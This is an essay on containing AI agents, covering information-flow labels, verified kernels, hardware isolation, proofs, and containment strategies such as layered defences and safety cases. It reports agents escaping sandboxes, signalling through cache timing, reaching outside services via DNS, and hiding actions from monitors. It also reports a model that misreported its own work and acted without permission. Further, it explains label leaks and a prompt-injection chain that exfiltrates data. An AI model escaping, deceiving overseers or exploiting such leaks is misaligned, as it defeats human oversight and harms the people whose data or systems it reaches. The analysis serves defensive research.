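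FIDES can relax its rules by letting a few bits of untrusted information through. Suppose the user wants the agent to check the latest emails and schedule a meeting if anyone has asked for one. The tool-less model reads the emails and may answer only "yes" or "no". The planning model uses that answer to decide whether to create the event, so at most one bit of the untrusted text influences its plan. This is a hard limit on information inside the agent and, as with an oracle, its safety depends on how much harm the worst answer could do. A false "yes" would only put an unwanted meeting in the calendar, but it could be expensive if the question were whether to pay a bill.

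### Leaks in the labels

Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to get past CaMeL's labels. One is a trick that computer scientists have known since the 1970s. Suppose a customer's bank balance is secret, and a program starts with two public values, A and B, both true. It then follows three instructions:

1. If the balance is above $1 million, make A false.
2. If A is true, make B false.
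3. If B is true, send an email to an outsider.

If the balance is large, A becomes false, and CaMeL labels it as secret. Because A is false, the program skips the change in the second instruction, and B stays true. CaMeL labels a value only when the program changes it, so B still counts as public and the email goes out. If the balance is small, B becomes false and no email goes out. Either way, the outsider learns whether the customer is a millionaire.

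The other leak comes from the code around the interpreter, which retries when a policy blocks the program. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. One bit may be tolerable, but nothing limits the number of attempts, so 256 attempts could leak a 256-bit key.

A stranger's email can't easily exploit the first leak, because the planning model writes the program before anyone reads the email. But a planning model with its own aims could deliberately write a program that exploits it. CaMeL and FIDES both trust the planner, because they are designed to protect an honest agent from strangers. If the agent itself is the adversary, fixing the plan in advance doesn't help, because the agent writes the plan. Only the labels and policies still restrict it, so any leak in them is much more serious.

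Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that labels every value at every step. They proved in the proof assistant Lean that no program in the language lets secret data influence public data, except through whether the program finishes. The theorem covers programs that the model writes during a run. It also applies to the actual interpreter that calls the model, which they believe is a first.

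An agent built this way did about as well on AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The theorem rules out only flows that the labels and policy forbid, so an attack that doesn't need one can still succeed.

A proof may cover a system's design but not the code that people run. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* (2026) describes a free sandbox for coding agents. Its developers call the design verified, and a computer checked a formal model of it, but the program that people install is separate code and can have its own bugs.

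### When agents give one another orders

A guarantee for each agent doesn't necessarily extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One searched a database, one sent notifications, and a coordinator directed the other two. The user asked the coordinator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

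The first two agents to handle the data worked correctly. The database agent returned the data without its planning model reading it, and the coordinator used a model without tools to write the summary. But the coordinator put the summary into its order to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole order as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data out.

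Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if even one tool returns untrusted data. They fix this by sending orders and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving planner never reads the data. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels.

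This would also hinder the worms that Green worries about, since a message from another agent would count as data. But an agent whose job is to act on such messages would have the same problem as one that has to follow instructions in a file.

Other researchers are trying to enforce proved rules on agents that run ordinary programs. *Tether* (2026) pairs a verified policy engine with a sandbox that works out what the agent is doing by tracking files, programs and network calls.

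### A kernel with a proof

All of these systems run on an operating system. Its core, called the kernel (unrelated to Lean's), controls the memory and determines what each program may use. An agent that takes over the kernel can ignore every rule enforced above it.

seL4 is a small kernel with the most thorough proofs of any. Its developers linked the rules they wanted to the instructions the processor runs:

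- They wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do.
- They proved that about 10,000 lines of code in the programming language C do exactly that and nothing more.
- They used automatic tools to prove that the compiled version matches the C code. As Heiser (2026) explains, people therefore don't have to trust the compiler, a program with hundreds of thousands of lines that probably contains bugs.
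- They proved that a kernel meeting the specification keeps programs apart, so that one cannot change or read another's data without permission.

Some of seL4's proofs cover only certain types of processor. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4, completed the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors in August.

According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional fault in the verified code since they finished the first proof in 2009. They have found small faults in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. In July 2026, for example, they announced a fix for a possible crash in the code that handles the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the proofs assume the kernel manages correctly (seL4, 2026).

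seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the other premises. People have to trust about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware must work as its makers specify. Devices that can write directly to memory, such as many network cards, must not overwrite the kernel, so the software that operates them needs its own proof. This last premise is awkward for AI, because the graphics processors that run large models also access memory directly.

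The isolation theorem also assumes that people set the system up correctly. If an administrator gives two programs access to the same folder, seL4 will let both use it. The attack on Claude Cowork, in which the filter allowed an upload to an approved address, would still work on a proved kernel with a proved filter.

### Where verified systems fail

seL4's record comes from its own developers. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, provide an outside test of other verified software. They examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Their search for faults in the verified protocols took more than eight months, and they found none there, although such faults are common in mature systems without proofs.

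They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | It allowed the system to carry out one request twice |
| Checking tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |

In one system, a user could ask for a record whose name contained a line break followed by another command. The connecting code passed the text on unchanged, and the server read it as two requests and then gave wrong answers to other requests. The proof assumed that each message contained one request, and the connecting code broke that assumption. The coordinator's order to the notification agent failed in much the same way, since data passed from one component to another and was treated as an instruction.

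Fonseca and colleagues studied only three systems, all research prototypes. They concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed faults in the operating systems underneath. Still, the connecting parts usually came to only a few hundred lines, and an automatic testing tool could find 13 of the 16 bugs. Both defenders and attackers of a proved system therefore know where to look for bugs.

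### Secrets in the processor's timing

The most serious broken assumption so far concerned the processor. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched may stay in the cache. Another program can then time its own reads from different parts of memory and work out what the first program was handling. In 2018 researchers announced a family of such attacks, called Spectre.

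The processors affected by Spectre gave the right results, but the time they took depended on secrets. Proofs of confidentiality generally leave timing out, so Spectre did not disprove any theorem about software. seL4's proof covers the places where the kernel stores data but not timing channels. Sison (2026) describes work towards a proof that seL4 also closes these channels, provided that the processor has the necessary mechanisms. If this succeeds, people will have to trust those mechanisms instead of assuming that timing reveals nothing.

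*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes changing the hardware instead. A *hypervisor* is the software that runs and supervises virtual machines, and it normally shares a processor with them. Guillotine would give the AI and the hypervisor separate processor cores and memory, with no wires from the AI's cores to the hypervisor's memory. Most of the state that Spectre-like attacks read would therefore not be shared.

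To use a device, the AI would write a request in a small shared region of memory and send a signal. The hypervisor would examine the request, operate the device itself and put the result in the shared region. It could also pause the AI's cores, read everything in their memory and switch them off.

The AI couldn't load new machine code onto its own cores, a rule meant to stop it from improving itself. A coding agent would presumably have to compile and test its programs on another machine, which would also need to be contained.

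Mickens and colleagues want a formal proof for the hypervisor and physical measures in case it fails. Their design, Guillotine, has six levels of isolation, from normal use through cutting the cables to destroying the data centre by fire or flood. It takes three of seven administrators to tighten the isolation and five to relax it, so the AI would have to win over most of them. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the system shuts down.

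Nobody has shown that a full version of Guillotine works, and its weakest part is the detector. At the normal level, the AI can still send outputs, and the detector has to judge whether the AI's behaviour is malicious. Mickens and colleagues include the detector in the trusted computing base but leave its design open. Proving the hypervisor correct would ensure that every request goes through the detector, but not that the detector recognises a harmful one.

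### How far proofs can go

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make the most ambitious case for proofs in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They start from the fact that no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. As with the sealed theorem prover, people could have an AI they don't trust write software and a proof that it is safe, and run the software only if the proof passes. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this approach to hardware, and they consider the approach the only way to guarantee control of very powerful AI.

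*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) lists three things such a guarantee needs: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may bound the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols. The proof applies to a physical system only as far as the model of that system is accurate and people have measured the starting conditions. Dickson thinks adequate models are far out of reach for the threats people fear most. For example, proving that a new genetic sequence is harmless would require modeling its effects on the human body. Physical systems also wear out, and people tamper with them, so someone has to keep inspecting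 them.

seL4's developers acknowledge that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to check them by other means. But seL4's record shows that a proof can be very valuable without being an absolute guarantee.

The strength of Dickson's objection therefore depends on what people want to prove. Proving that one program cannot write to another's memory requires a model of the processor, which engineers have because they designed it, whereas proving that an email will not mislead Alice requires a model of Alice. Containment mostly needs proofs of the first kind, so the objection is much weaker against a proof that an agent is contained than against attempts to prove which of its permitted actions are safe.

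Kan's experiment with Iris suggests that AI provers may reduce the work of writing proofs. This makes Tegmark and Omohundro's plan more practical than it was in 2023, although faster provers don't provide a model of Alice.

### Why containment can be undecidable and still possible

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) appear to rule out the whole approach. Their *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* proves that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. The proof goes like this:

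1. Suppose such a checker exists.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program that runs P where it can't affect anyone and then, if P finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes, so the checker can determine whether P finishes.
4. P could be any program, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. The checker therefore cannot exist.

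The theorem is correct, but it proves less than the title suggests. It shows that no checker can give the right answer for every program, but a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible. People can refuse to run any program that the checker can't prove safe, though this means refusing some harmless ones. FIDES similarly treats any plan made after reading a stranger's email as suspect, and it loses useful work because most such plans are harmless.

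A proof about an enclosure can also hold for every program that might run inside it, so nobody has to predict what a particular program will do. The new program in the second step can harm people only if something carries out its harmful command. If its only output is one of the two lamps, it can convey only one bit per answer, whether or not P ever finishes. Moon and Varshney's proof likewise holds whatever the AI requests.

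### What remains to be trusted

Suppose a company ran Dana's assistant in a proved language on a proved kernel. A hostile agent could no longer exploit an ordinary programming error in either. It could still look for a fault in the connecting code, a device that writes to memory, a signal in the processor's timing or a mistake in the labels. The proof would reduce the builders' work. With seL4, people have to inspect about 1,500 lines of the kernel by hand, instead of more than 11,000.

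Proofs therefore weaken the first step of the argument, that hard limits mostly restrict information. If a proof's premises hold, a rule such as "never pay anyone who is not on the list" can be a hard limit on action. Proofs do less to weaken the third step, that limits loose enough for useful work also let serious harm through, because the company still has to write the list and a supplier on it may be dishonest.

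The premises also have to stay true after the machine is built. A proof about a sealed machine doesn't cover a network card that a technician adds later. Mickens and colleagues want people to inspect Guillotine machines for damage and for new hardware, which an AI might persuade a technician to install.

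## Containment strategies drawn from these cases

Every arrangement described so far still requires people to trust something, such as a list of suppliers, a network card or the person who acts on an answer. Builders and critics of AI agents defend five ways of dealing with this. They disagree mainly about the three steps of the argument: that hard limits mostly restrict information, that paid work needs wide access, and that limits loose enough for that work also allow serious harm.

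### Cap the damage and add layers

Anthropic and OpenAI in effect accept all three steps. Both companies expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes, so they try to limit the damage a failure can do and back up each safeguard with others.

Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but wider access keeps increasing the possible damage. If the chance falls tenfold while the damage grows twentyfold, the expected harm doubles. Anthropic still thinks the risk is often worth taking, because a company loses a lot by refusing an agent that can do a whole team's work. But in April 2026 it held back its Claude Mythos Preview model because the potential damage was too great. It expects to release similar models more widely once defenders have strengthened critical systems.

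OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the attack on Hugging Face that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone". During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, it depends more on *alignment*, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend. This fits the argument that a sandbox matters less once an agent has to do useful work.

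Extra layers of containment help most when they fail independently. Suppose an agent has to get past a sandbox, a virtual machine and a monitor, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in a million. But if all three run on the same processor, and a fault in it defeats them all 0.1% of the time, they fail together about once in a thousand, almost always because of the shared fault.

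| Layers, each failing 1% of the time | How often all fail together |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Four independent layers | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| Three layers with the shared fault | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Four layers with the shared fault | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers with the shared fault and one without it | About 1 in 100,000 |

Adding a fourth layer of containment barely reduces the risk if it has the same fault as the others, but reduces it a hundredfold if it doesn't. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommended combining different kinds of mechanisms.

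OpenAI found a shared weakness of this sort when it had its own agents attack its defences. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents signalled to one another through the timing of a processor's cache. Separate sandboxes don't block this signal if they share the cache. OpenAI responded partly by training its monitoring system to look for agents that try to collaborate, which adds a different kind of defence.

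OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the models being monitored. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI systems, which examine what the model did and why. For the most urgent alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

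This system caught the agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS in September. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert because OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like.

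How often the layers fail together matters most. In OpenAI's tests, agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. But the company said it found no route agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out that agents could have done so with more effort. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported in October that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI says it has since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

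The failure rates in the table also hold only if failures happen by chance. An agent that finds the 1% of attempts that work can repeat them, and the layer then fails nearly every time.

Another objection is that the company chooses how much risk to accept, while outsiders bear much of the harm. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would accept some interference if OpenAI could easily afford the damage and paid for it, but not if the damage had no limit. The strategy therefore depends more on the cap on damage than on the layers of defence. The strategy would look much worse if a single fault defeated both a company's sandbox and its monitor, or if an agent did far more damage than its owner had thought possible.

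### Narrow the channel as capability rises

A company could instead give a more capable system less access. *The AGI Containment Problem* sorts containment measures by how much they burden the people who use them. *Light* measures are about as burdensome as adopting a new software library, and an accessible off switch adds almost no burden. *Medium* measures noticeably reduce performance or slow development. *Heavy* measures, such as restricting the system to multiple-choice answers, severely limit its usefulness.

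In their 2016 paper, James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy thought that existing research needed only light containment measures, but they expected these to be inadequate for a system that had shown it could improve itself. Above some level of intelligence, they would forbid two-way conversation with an untrusted system, and at a still higher level they would treat even its log files as hazardous.

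They feared conversation partly because of an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and another person played its gatekeeper. If Anyone Builds It describes one game in which the gatekeeper stood to lose $20 by letting the AI out and did so anyway. Other people have repeated the result. The conversation was private, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeeper, and people may give in more easily in a role-playing game than in a real job. But the experiment does show that talking someone out of a firm intention doesn't require superhuman ability.

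People who grade containment this way accept the three steps and deliberately give up useful work when the danger becomes too great. The main practical difficulty is that they must know how capable a system is before deciding how tightly to contain it, and testing it may itself be dangerous. If a system's abilities grow suddenly, they may also learn too late that it needed tighter containment.

OpenAI faced the problem of measurement when it proposed common safety thresholds on 30 November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed each threshold. The proposed measure is *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is about as uncertain as if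 it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time, so a lower figure means better prediction.

But perplexity misses abilities a model gains by reasoning through a problem in steps, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore leave a system in light containment after it had learned to plan an escape. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki also considers perplexity figures from different laboratories hard to compare. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's own figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

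AI companies also have a commercial reason to avoid this strategy, because their customers want the most capable models to do the most work. Anthropic, for example, has given Claude more access as the model has improved.

Companies can restrict a model's access to the outside world most tightly while they know least about it, then loosen the limits as they gather evidence. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not yet have finished their safety training. To let them practise web tasks, the company built an "offline world" of stored web pages, with browsers and other tools that work inside it. OpenAI says that training and most testing don't need the live internet.

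The offline world is a useful exception to step 2 because agents can learn a job there without the wide access that the job normally requires. They still need that access to do the job for a customer. For example, an agent can learn how to order a printer from a stored copy of a shop's website, but it needs the live site to place a real order.

Engadget notes that OpenAI hasn't said what improvements would justify restoring internet access. Without a stated condition, outsiders can't tell whether a decision is based on evidence or commercial pressure. If companies keep giving each new model wider access before they have better evidence about how it behaves, graded containment will have failed in practice, even if the theory is sound.

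### Build services and tools without agency

Some researchers reject step 2. They think society can get most of the value of advanced AI from systems that aren't general-purpose agents.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described "comprehensive AI services." One service might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third test the designs. Each would do a bounded task with bounded resources and then deliver its result. People could even use services to develop better AI, so very high ability would not require a single system with its own long-term goals.

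A related proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and he recommends "tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be far better than people at that task but unable to do anything else.

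*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a general AI system without agency. This "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and give the probability that an answer is true, but it would have no goals in the world. People could use it for research, or have it check other AI systems by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm.

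Users can add the agency back with a short program that repeats three steps:

1. Ask the system which command is most likely to bring the user closer to a goal.
2. Run that command.
3. Tell the system what happened, and ask again.

The combination is an agent, even though the system inside it only answers questions. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi objects that "We can and will make it an agent." He also expects competition to push out the human overseer. Tools that act account for a growing share of downloads, which is consistent with his prediction.

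Repeating the question adds agency but not generality. In such a loop, the protein program would explore protein shapes by itself but still couldn't write an email. The objection is therefore much stronger against a general question-answerer like Bengio's than against narrow services like Drexler's. But a user could connect hundreds of narrow services to a planning program, and the result might be general enough to be dangerous.

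Bengio also proposes using the Scientist AI, which is not an agent, to restrain the agents that people will build anyway. If those agents take many actions, the risk threshold for allowing each one must be strict. If the Scientist AI allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and agents take a million actions a day, the rule permits an average of up to one disaster a day. The risk estimates also have to be accurate, since an agent can look for actions whose danger the Scientist AI underestimates.

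Aguirre would use the law to keep people from adding the agency back. He proposes limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties he considers dangerous. These rules would give companies a financial reason to sell tools instead. But limits on computing power become harder to enforce as people learn to do more with less of it.

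Much of the evidence about this strategy will come from what customers buy. If they can buy good narrow services for most of their work and still pay far more for general agents, step 2 is true enough that the strategy will fail without legal restrictions. So far, few customers have had that choice for software work.

### Rely on the system's motives, or don't build it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished limiting what an AI can do from shaping what it wants. He considered such limits useful during development but temporary at best, because people would eventually have to get a superintelligence's motives right unless they meant to keep it locked up forever.

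Although they work on containment, Babcock and colleagues agree that a system that had learned human values and let people correct its faults would not need a container. But developers rarely get anything so difficult right the first time, so the researchers want a container for testing attempts to build such a system.

A container can also protect other safeguards. Bostrom suggested *tripwires*, which shut a system down if it behaves dangerously. An AI with full control of its hardware could remove them. Barriers inside the container could stop the AI from reaching the tripwires or learning which ones exist.

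Relying on motives is also risky because newer models don't always behave better. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because tests showed it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. Thezvi quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was less honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's tests caught these problems before release, but a company can't assume that the next round of training will fix a model's motives.

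Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

Yudkowsky and Soares instead conclude from the difficulty of containment that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. On their page about boxing, they argue that developers won't contain such a system and that containment "wouldn't work if they did." They call the idea of a box "rather quaint" because developers connect their systems to everything they can. If one company didn't, they argue, a more reckless one would overtake it.

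Regulation could remove the advantage of ignoring containment by requiring it of every company. OpenAI, which says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, wants common standards for the same reason, though its proposal doesn't specify who would enforce them. Some legal basis for such regulation already exists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers some risks of models used only inside the company getting around human oversight. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until an outside body had approved its safeguards.

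OpenAI's offline training also counts against "They won't", although it took a serious attack to prompt it. The page assumes that laboratories train their systems on internet-connected computers. OpenAI has now disconnected its whole training cluster from the internet, though its finished products remain connected.

Regulation doesn't answer the second claim. A law can require a box but can't ensure that it's strong enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who uses a superintelligence's inventions has already let it out. They compare checking such an invention with trying to understand a machine built by aliens who want to deceive you. They accept step 3 in its most extreme form, which makes their position hard to test with weaker systems. If people learned to check complicated designs from AI systems much more capable than themselves, and kept finding deliberately hidden faults,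 that would be real evidence against their position. Sealed theorem provers provide a little such evidence, but only where somebody can state the whole requirement formally.

### Require a written safety case

Anyone who accepts that containment depends on engineering can ask for proof that the engineering is good. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

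On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because AI models become complicated in new ways at each level of capability.

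A simple case for containing a training run might rest on three claims, each with its own evidence:

1. Agents in the run can't reach the live internet. The evidence is that capable agents have tried and failed.
2. If an agent does get out, staff will know within 20 minutes and can stop it. The evidence comes from drills and past alerts.
3. An agent can't do serious harm in 20 minutes. The evidence is how long earlier attacks took.

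The September escape would have disproved the first claim but not the second, since a person was reviewing the alert after about 18 minutes. The third claim looks plausible if the worst danger is a long attack like the one on Hugging Face. But an agent can send out a stolen password in one message, so the builders would also have to show that the agent couldn't reach any passwords.

OpenAI's guidelines require the case to cover the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring. They are also meant to stop a training team from approving its own work. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that someone from another team must look for holes in the case and write a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, the run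 pauses automatically. A newly discovered weakness that might undermine the case is supposed to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

The guidelines appeared during the last of OpenAI's three interruptions to training and research in 2026:

- Right after the Hugging Face attack in July, it stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored the jobs one by one, under stricter controls.
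- In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the time.
- On 20 September, after the escape through DNS, it paused the training of its most capable models again, and resumed on 1 October.

The last pause ended after 11 days, once OpenAI had attacked its own defences, fixed the faults it found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. One of those faults was in Brotli, a compression tool used in much web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying bug in February, before anyone knew that attackers could exploit it, but had not released a new version.

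The pauses show that a company can stop valuable work when its containment fails. They are weaker evidence for safety cases, because OpenAI paused after each escape, whereas a safety case is supposed to prevent an unsafe run from starting. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any incident.

MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has a general objection to plans of this kind. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* warns that a list of worrying scenarios can have fatal gaps, since an unfamiliar kind of system may do things nobody could have listed. Similarly, thezvi considers OpenAI's guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted escape as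 an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, so that a company learns about a model's intentions before a safeguard fails.

The dissenting report is a partial reply, because its author is supposed to look for what the list left out. Outside reviewers may do this better. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess its models and safeguards to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months inside the company examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of reviewers but says they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

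David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before he resigned, doubts that more rules will be enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blames a culture of rushing from one launch to the next. He wants AI laboratories to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human mistakes. His proposal is compatible with safety cases, which those industries also use, but a hurried team can write a persuasive case even for an unsafe system.

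Safety cases for training also don't settle whether useful agents can be contained. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines leave out deployment, where agents need the wide access that step 2 describes. OpenAI has since said a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The hardest claim to support for a deployed agent would be that nothing it is permitted to do can cause serious harm.

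If an agent escaped from an approved run by a route that neither the case nor the dissenting report had considered, that would be strong evidence that the method gives false confidence. If the senior leaders never use their vetoes, outsiders will need to see some of the rejected drafts to know whether the reviews have any effect.
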